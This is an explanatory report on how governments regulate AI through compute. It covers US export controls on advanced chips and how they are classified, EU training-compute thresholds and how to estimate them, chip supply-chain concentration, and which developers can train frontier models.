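# Which AI developers face compute controls, and how their compliance with safety rules is checked

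## Two kinds of compute control, and how training compute is measured

In artificial intelligence, compute means either the specialised chips that developers use to build and run AI models or the amount of calculation those chips perform. Governments regulate AI through compute in two ways. Access controls restrict who may buy, receive or rent advanced AI chips, and the most important are US export controls. Compute thresholds are amounts of calculation set in safety laws. A developer that uses more than the threshold amount to train a model has extra duties, such as assessing the model for severe risks and reporting serious incidents.

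Whether an access control applies to a company depends mainly on where the company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. Whether a compute threshold applies depends on how much computation went into a model and where the developer offers it. Chinese developers therefore mainly face access controls. The largest US developers can buy chips at home without an export licence, and mainly face thresholds. Developers from either country may fall under European Union law if they sell in the EU.

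### Whom each rule reaches

US rules have for some time required a licence to export certain advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. Renting was a greyer area. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, describes the position of Chinese companies that used such chips through data centres in third countries as "less settled". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026, applies the headquarters test to that case too, where the data centre supplies a significant volume of computing power. (The Bureau, or BIS, is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.)

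Destination still matters, because the same rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips will reach unauthorised buyers. But the rule exempts companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the Bureau receives certain reports, so the owner's home country can also affect whether a licence is needed.

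The EU AI Act, by contrast, covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, as the legal publisher Chambers explains in *Navigating the EU's AI Act key guidelines for general purpose AI providers*.

If a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore wants to train a small model, far below any threshold, a supplier still needs a US licence to ship it advanced chips. A Californian company can buy the same chips without a licence, even to train the largest model in the world, but must then meet whatever duties the safety laws attach to a model of that size. If the Beijing company later trains a very large model and offers it in France, it must meet the EU duties as well.

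### Training, inference and the machines that do them

The models at issue are artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the developer feeds the network enormous quantities of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question.

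Developers use AI chips for both jobs. These are processors that perform many simple multiplications at once, and they descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to render images. A cluster is a set of chips linked by a fast network so they can work as a single system. A data centre is an industrial building that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

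Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest current level of capability, usually occupies a large cluster of chips for two to four months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research service. Running a trained model, called inference, takes less compute per copy but more in total. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips, but that serving a popular model takes thousands. They judge that most AI compute goes to inference, based on company estimates, including Google's that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021. These figures are old and come from firms with very different businesses, so they are better evidence that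 inference uses a majority of compute than that it uses any particular share.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute thresholds and found that all of them count training compute and none imposes a duty based on inference. A developer can therefore improve a finished model's performance by letting it compute for longer on each question, without bringing the model closer to a threshold. Access controls cover both uses, because a company without chips can neither train a model nor run one at scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites both training and running models as reasons for its rule on renting compute.

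### Why regulators chose compute

Compute is one of three technical ingredients of an AI model, along with data and algorithms. The case for regulating compute rather than the other two starts from its link to capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which a model's errors on its training task fall smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Developers have acted on these findings. Sastry and colleagues cite figures showing that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

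That paper, by researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, describes in detail four properties that also make compute a practical means for governments to regulate AI.

Large compute clusters are detectable because they need big buildings, cooling plant and a lot of electricity. In the paper's example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. The paper concedes that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal what the chips are doing.

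Compute is excludable, meaning whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. A chip also has a finite capacity, so one user's calculation displaces another's. Data and algorithms have neither feature, because anyone who has a copy can make more at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

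A handful of firms dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication and the machines that print them, so a government with influence over those firms can set conditions on nearly the whole supply.

The remaining property, that compute is quantifiable, is more questionable than the others. The paper's summary describes computing power as "easily measured, reported, and verified". This is roughly right for hardware. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, and US export rules assess those specifications using their own measure, total processing performance. But a compute threshold applies to the number of operations used to train a particular model, which can't be read off a chip's data sheet. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the two quantities in a footnote and add that measures of training compute are not fully standardised. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance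 of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it compared rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of confirming them.

Another argument for thresholds is that a high one affects only the few companies that can carry out frontier training runs, each of which does so once or twice a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists this among the main advantages. The advantage lasts only while the threshold stays near the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) to February 2025. By extrapolation, it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

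### The formula

Four numbers give an estimate of training compute:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training**

Peak FLOP/s is the most operations a chip can perform per second, according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips achieve in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and for earlier steps to finish. The European Commission (2025) gives developers this formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If the number of chips changes during training, it tells them to apply the formula to each period and add up the results.

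An H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. At an assumed 40% utilisation, it performs about 396 trillion useful operations a second, or about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would therefore take about 2,900 chips running for a hundred days.

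| H100s needed for a 100-day run | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 | 2,900 | 2,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 39,000 | 29,000 | 23,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 195,000 | 146,000 | 117,000 |

The 40% is an assumption, the midpoint of the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues give as usual for language models. The European Commission uses 50% in its worked examples, while Epoch AI assumed 30% in an estimate for an older OpenAI model. Assuming 30% instead of 50% raises the number of chips by two thirds.

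A longer run needs proportionally fewer chips. Over a full year, about 8,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, though Erben and colleagues report a general belief that training runs are unlikely ever to last longer than that. The 10^25 run in the table would be much easier to overlook than the 5 × 10^26 run because its servers would draw far less power. At the paper's rate of 10.2 kilowatts for a server of eight H100s, the servers would draw under 4 megawatts for the 10^25 run, about 37 for the 10^26 run, and almost 190 for the 5 × 10^26 run.

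A developer's own utilisation figures can also be surprisingly high. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on a pair of language models, applies the Commission's formula stage by stage. For the larger model, it uses utilisation values that the developer measured while training the smaller one. The result is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times what a flat 30% would have given. One long stage ran at a reported 85%, far above the usual range. An auditor would want to know whether that figure means operations as a share of peak or only the share of time the chips were busy, which can be much higher. The answer makes no legal difference here, because even at 100% utilisation the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. Anyone who knows only the chips and the dates can assume 100% utilisation to calculate an upper limit on the true figure.

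A chip typically performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit at the same utilisation would therefore need about half the chips in the table.

### Checking the figure another way

Someone who knows the model's design can skip the hardware. For a standard language model,

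**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

where tokens are the fragments of words that the model processes. The six comes from two operations per parameter when the data passes forward through the network, and about twice that again for the backward pass that works out the adjustments. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, one of the European Commission's examples, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

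For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from this shortcut and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Meta used 16,384 H100s. By the hardware formula, those chips would need about 68 days at 40% utilisation to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is a plausible length for such a run. The two methods still tend to agree within a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique, it exposes fewer trade secrets, and a cloud provider could in principle confirm parts of it.

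### What goes into the count

Both formulas require deciding which calculations to count toward the model's total. The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer has another model write 100 practice examples, keeps the best ten and does not make them public, the developer should count the compute used to write all 100. Erben and colleagues would have excluded this kind of synthetic data because it is hard to trace and developers can reuse it for other models, but the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

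The exclusions are large, though. Developers do not have to count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or training auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs, they also do not have to count the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore gain much of the larger model's ability while its official compute figure stays low.

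Late adjustments to a model can also matter more than the compute they use would suggest. Erben and colleagues calculate that a round of preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, a version of Llama that other researchers refined, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model. The average test score rose only slightly, but they warn that techniques using so little compute can improve particular abilities that matter for severe risks. The threshold is therefore a fair guide to which models belong to the frontier, but it doesn't reliably show what a developer did to one of them afterwards.

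The Commission accepts any method of estimating total compute that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, as long as the provider documents its assumptions. A provider could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took slightly more than 10^25.

### H100-equivalents

Developers also use chips other than the H100, including Google's and Amazon's own designs and faster Nvidia models released since. To add up these different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* uses this unit to estimate the computing capacity of five frontier developers from financial filings, analysts' estimates and disclosures about electrical power.

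The conversion is rough because it leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which affect how well a cluster trains. The table above uses the H100's 16-bit rate, so it works with H100-equivalents only for chips that slow down in the same proportion as the H100 when they switch from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers.

The H100-equivalent is accurate enough for order-of-magnitude comparisons. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would use 29,000 chips, or about 0.2% of that capacity, and a run five times as large would use about 1%.

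## Who makes the chips and who can train a frontier model

An AI chip passes through several companies before it is used for training. A factory, usually in Taiwan, makes the processor, using a Dutch machine to print the circuit, and Korean or American memory is installed beside it. The company that designed the chip, usually a US company, then sells it to a data centre owner or installs it in its own data centre. At some of these steps, a single company has most or all of the market.

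### From lithography machine to data centre

The fabrication shares in the table come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) and the memory shares from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The last two rows are based on Epoch AI estimates.

| Step | Main suppliers | Latest share | Home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
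| Fabrication | TSMC; Samsung; SMIC | 72.5%; 5.9%; 5.4% of foundry revenue, Q2 2026 | Taiwan; South Korea; China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix; Samsung; Micron | 50%; 33%; 18%, Q2 2026 | South Korea; South Korea; US |
| Chip design | Nvidia; Google; others, including AMD, Amazon and Huawei | About 65%; 20%; 15% of computing power sold by the end of 2025 | US (China for Huawei) |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% of computing power owned, Q4 2025 | US for the owners; the host country for each site |

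US authority extends further than the last column suggests, because US export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology.

Lithography prints a circuit onto a silicon wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) says the company sold only 17 EUV systems in the third quarter of 2026, for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. ASML expects demand to exceed what it can build in 2027 and 2028. Taiwan and South Korea accounted for 63% of its equipment sales that quarter, counting machines of all types, and the US accounted for 13%, so most new factory capacity is still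 going to East Asia.

TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs. Its 72.5% share is only a rough guide to its hold on AI processors, because it covers all kinds of chips, including those for phones and cars. A better sign is that orders for AI chips kept TSMC's 5/4nm and 3nm production lines fully booked in the second quarter, according to TrendForce. The nanometre figures are names for manufacturing generations, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Intel and Samsung can also work at this level. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that both brought 2nm chips to market early in 2026, before TSMC did, but these were laptop and phone processors, which are much smaller than AI chips.

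The finished processor then needs advanced packaging, which joins it to its memory on a shared base so data can travel between them quickly. TSMC does much of this work too. Counterpoint Research (2026) lists tight supply in advanced packaging among the reasons for TSMC's high market share. A designer that found another factory to make its processors might therefore still have to wait for packaging.

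High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that supply the processor with data. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, still have over 80% of the market, although SK Hynix's share fell from 64% to 50% in a year while Samsung's more than doubled. HBM is a specialised form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and all DRAM is scarce. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives worldwide DRAM revenue of more than $192.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 24.5% from the previous quarter, mainly because prices rose. Large North American cloud companies have signed multi-year supply agreements, and price ceilings in such agreements now cover nearly half of all purchases. Buyers without one are more exposed to price increases.

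Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. That may change, since Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom plans to sell Google's chips (TPUs) to outside customers such as Anthropic. A company that designs its own chips depends less on Nvidia but still competes for the same factories and memory.

Finally, the chips need a building with enough electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's AI chips, as counted by Epoch AI in January, would need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. Power, land and permits depend on the site's local and national authorities, and there are far more possible hosts than chip factories. A delivered chip takes between a few weeks and about six months to start running.

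### Who owns the chips

The five companies in the last row of the table are called hyperscalers because of the size of their data-centre fleets. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025.

No public register of chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates how many were sold by dividing the chip sellers' revenue by average prices, and then splits the total among buyers. For Nvidia, it relies mainly on the company's disclosure to investors that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half divides between them, and Epoch AI checks their estimates against each company's capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's estimated share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from about 11% to 13% in 2025, because at 11% Nvidia would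 have been taking a shrinking part of Meta's budget just as Meta was spending heavily on AI. To express its uncertainty, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

Google owned an estimated 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total and more than any other owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that TPUs made up almost 4 million of these, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Meta owned about 2.3 million, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned roughly 7 million. Among neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, CoreWeave owned the most, with about 850,000.

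The 71% is a share of only the chips that Epoch AI tracks. It also measures ownership loosely, because outside investors own part of some sites and a hyperscaler may have rented most of its chips to others.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that these two and xAI, now part of SpaceX, probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by then (this total replaces the January figure of 15 million). Because chips take time to install, probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running, so the three developers used roughly 20% to 30% of working capacity. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

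In September, Epoch AI published separate estimates for five developers. They cover research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main source of chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
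| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own sites in Memphis |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or between 38% and 51% of working capacity.

The figure for OpenAI has the best support. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides that power among Nvidia's chip models in proportion to Nvidia's sales and converts the result to H100-equivalents. It allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other building loads, which would mean fewer chips. As a check, it also makes an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the year, which gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

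The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power. A competitor's estimate is weaker evidence than a company's own disclosure, and spending data suggests a lower figure. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but by the memo's figures, it had about three quarters as much power. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain some of the gap. The lower end of the interval still looks safe, because Amazon's Indiana campus, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic was renting many more chips elsewhere.

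Google's and Meta's chip fleets are easier to estimate than the share each company gives to its frontier developer. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and businesses that use DeepMind's models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets 46% of Google's working fleet, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%. For Meta, it assumes a share of about half and describes its range as "vibe-sy".

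These estimates are now almost a year old. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and in May Epoch AI thought that OpenAI and Anthropic could each grow about as fast in 2026. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

### Who can train a frontier model

A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The ability to do a run of this size is no longer a good test of who can compete at the frontier, because the first model passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. According to Epoch AI, the compute used for the largest language-model runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, although little is known about closed models since early 2025. If growth continued at that rate from the first 10^26 model, the frontier would have reached 10^27 FLOP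 between July and October 2026. A 100-day run of that size needs about 290,000 H100-equivalents.

The next table shows how long various holders would take if they put every chip they have into one run.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | Days to 10^26 FLOP | Days to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 2 | 17 |
| SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 615,000 | 5 | 48 |
| Tesla, September 2025 | 120,000 | 24 | 240 |
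| Mistral's Bruno cluster, France, July 2026 | about 35,000 | 84 | 840 |
| JUPITER supercomputer, Germany, July 2026 | about 24,000 | 120 | 1,240 |

No developer could really use its whole fleet for one training run. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a fifth of the fleet were free for one run, OpenAI would need 84 days to reach 10^27 operations and SpaceXAI nearly eight months. The chips also have to be in the same place or be connected by very fast links. Some single sites are already big enough. Epoch AI puts the data centre that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, at about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026.

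On these numbers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta can all train a frontier model now. SpaceXAI probably can too, depending on how much of its hardware it keeps for itself. It has rented Colossus 1 and part of its second site, Colossus 2, to Anthropic, but plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Training a frontier model also takes skilled researchers. Microsoft and Amazon own enough chips and have their own model divisions, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* judges those divisions much less advanced than Google's and Meta's.

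Other companies would have to rent chips. Long-term contract prices in August 2025 were about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour, according to SemiAnalysis surveys that the research group Epoch AI uses. At those prices, the 10^27 run would cost $0.9 to $1.1 billion. Prices have since risen by about 30%, and a customer who wants only a few months would probably pay more. The experiments before a final run can also cost more than the run itself. A start-up with several billion dollars could attempt such a run if it found a cloud provider with hundreds of thousands of chips free at one site. Finding one may be harder than raising the money, because the leading developers have already reserved so much capacity.

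Mistral, the French developer, is one such company. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a count published by an investor, lists Mistral's Bruno cluster at 13,800 of Nvidia's recent Grace-Blackwell chips. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster could complete a 10^26-operation training run in under three months, but a 10^27-operation run would take more than two years. Tesla has more computing power than Mistral's cluster but uses it mainly for self-driving software.

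Universities, most start-ups and most governments can't train a frontier model on their own machines. JUPITER, one of Europe's largest public supercomputers, would need four months of full-time use to reach 10^26 operations. Some governments are backing much larger projects. Air Street Press's index lists a South Korean national programme of 260,000 chips and plans by the Saudi company Humain for up to 600,000. Either would be enough for a 10^27 run if completed. The index is less reliable on chips already in use. It lists only about 100,000 Grace-Blackwell chips in operation worldwide on 1 July 2026, roughly the number that Epoch AI thinks the Abilene site alone had installed by September 2025.

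### China's own supply

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly a million H100-equivalents, less than any one of the largest US hyperscalers owned. Epoch AI does not break the total down by company. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would use only about 3% of this computing power, so several Chinese developers may well be able to train at that level. A 10^27 FLOP run of the same length would use 29%, a large share for one company to gather.

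The 5% excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries and chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved Nvidia chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would more than double the Chinese total.

Legal purchases from Nvidia since 2022 come to about 400,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the million, about 600,000, comes from Huawei's Ascend chips and a smaller number of AMD chips. By this rough estimate, all the AI chips Huawei had sold by the end of 2025 provided no more compute than SpaceXAI's fleet. Even so, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, after tighter US controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports.

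Epoch AI's ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025. The number of chips Huawei can add in 2026 depends on the rest of the Chinese supply chain, above all the foundry SMIC and the supply of memory.

SMIC's revenue rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026 to more than $3 billion, and it has nearly caught up with Samsung's foundry business. But TrendForce attributes the growth to parts for PCs and notebooks, networking products, and the supporting chips that surround an AI processor, so the revenue figures are poor evidence of how many AI processors SMIC can make. SMIC's main handicap is that export controls keep EUV machines out of China. It has to print its finest patterns with older deep-ultraviolet machines, which need several passes where an EUV machine needs one. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce defects.

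China can still buy much of the older equipment, and accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October that a Chinese competitor still had "a very, very long way to go", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but no rival EUV machine is on the market, which supports his claim.

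Memory may be the tighter limit. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT raised its share of the world DRAM market from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, but in Counterpoint Research's figures for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron hold the whole market. If Huawei cannot buy from those three, it needs stockpiles, smuggled parts or Chinese HBM, which is still too scarce to appear in the market figures. The worldwide memory shortage makes this worse. UDN reports that TrendForce expects contract prices for DRAM, including HBM, to rise by another 15% to 20% in the last quarter of 2026.

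Chinese models can still be competitive. Epoch AI describes openly released models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". Developers with less compute can use smaller training runs and more efficient methods, and Chinese developers have had good reason to do both.

### What concentration gives a regulator, and what it costs

A government that could see the order books of ASML, TSMC, the three HBM makers and Nvidia would know about most new AI computing power before anyone switched it on. The five hyperscalers could tell it where most of the existing computing power is. Epoch AI has worked out much of this from investor statements and press reports, and an authority with the legal power to demand sales records could do it much more accurately.

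Using these chokepoints means depending on other governments and on the companies themselves. The US is home to most of the chip designers and the largest chip owners, but ASML answers first to the Dutch government, TSMC to Taiwan's, and SK Hynix and Samsung to South Korea's. US rules can put pressure on all of them, but those governments and companies hold the records and have their own interests to protect. ASML, for example, expects China to provide about 20% of its systems revenue in 2026. Fouquet also argued that cutting off more of its tools would give Chinese companies "a lot more motivation" to build their own. That argument serves ASML's interest in continuing to sell to China, but it describes a real drawback of using a chokepoint.

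The middle of the supply chain is also less concentrated than either end. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers and sells them. Epoch AI believes most smuggled chips passed through such assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. Owners other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI hold about a quarter of all Nvidia computing power. They include dozens of neoclouds and nationally backed projects. Together they have more than 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about eleven simultaneous training runs of 10^27 FLOP if somebody could bring the chips together.

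The hyperscalers would also have a conflict of interest in reporting on developers. Google competes with Anthropic and also rents it chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models and keep part of the revenue. The developers themselves disclose little. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total computing capacity over time, in gigawatts. To get these figures from any of the other four, a regulator would need either a law that compels disclosure or the company's consent.

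## Export licences for chips and chipmaking equipment

The US government controls this supply chain mainly through export licences. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the exporter is responsible for working out whether a shipment needs one. The exporter must classify the chip, then check the destination, the buyer's ultimate parent company and the intended use. Anyone who later sends the chips to another country, or passes them to someone else in the same country, must do the same.

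### Classifying the chip

Each product on the US control list has an export control classification number, or ECCN. Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set 3A090's current tests, which use two measurements.

The first is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For the H100, which performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

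**TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824**

If a chip handles several number formats, its highest result counts. For the H100, 8-bit numbers give almost the same result, because their shorter length cancels out the extra speed. The EU's count of training compute does not adjust for bit length.

The second measurement, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100's area is 814 mm², so its density is 19.4. Without this test, a designer could split one large processor into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, and sell customers more of them.

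A data-centre chip falls under paragraph 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Neither paragraph covers chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

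| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100, H800, H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | above 20 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below both paragraphs |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and its TPP is just 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. TPP does not measure memory, and the H20 has a lot of fast memory, which makes it much better at running models than its TPP suggests.

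### Destination, owner and use

The exporter next looks up the destination. Advanced chips need a licence for Macau and for countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. They also need one for countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which raise national-security or missile-technology concerns. The November 2026 rule on remote access restored this list after a period of legal uncertainty and added five countries. A shipment to Germany needs no licence on grounds of destination.

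A chip shipment may still need a licence because of where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, under a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A German subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the Bureau's view that the requirement also covers shipments in which the restricted company is only an indirect purchaser.

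Exporters also check buyers against the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence for specified goods. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later, it suspended the change until 9 November 2026, and it may prolong the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). During the suspension, a listed company's subsidiary can buy goods without the licence its parent would need, unless another rule stops the sale.

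The last check is on how the exported goods will be used. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to restricted companies. Other controls cover military uses, supercomputers and advanced chip factories.

An exporter that needs a licence applies through SNAP-R, the Bureau's online system. Under the August 2026 instructions for AI chips, reproduced on CustomsMobile, the applicant adds up the TPP of every chip in the order, so an application for 1,000 H100s would give a total of 15,824,000. The Bureau's standard of review depends mainly on the destination and the buyer, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The examples below are for Blackwell chips and assume that none of the buyers rents computing power to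 restricted companies.

| Buyer and destination | Licence needed? | Standard of review |
|---|---|---|
| German company, Germany | No | None |
| US cloud company, Malaysia | No, if the exporter files monthly reports | None |
| Malaysian company, Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| Emirati company without approved status, UAE | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Beijing company's subsidiary, Singapore | Yes | Presumption of denial |

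A presumption of denial means the applicant will almost certainly fail unless it can show why its case is exceptional.

### Products made outside the United States

TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States, but US law still covers them under the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a commentary by trade lawyers, explains that the rule gives the Bureau authority over a foreign-made item if it was designed with US technology or software or made on US-designed equipment. Nearly every advanced chip meets at least one of these conditions. A Taiwanese foundry can therefore need a US licence to ship a processor to the Shanghai company that designed it.

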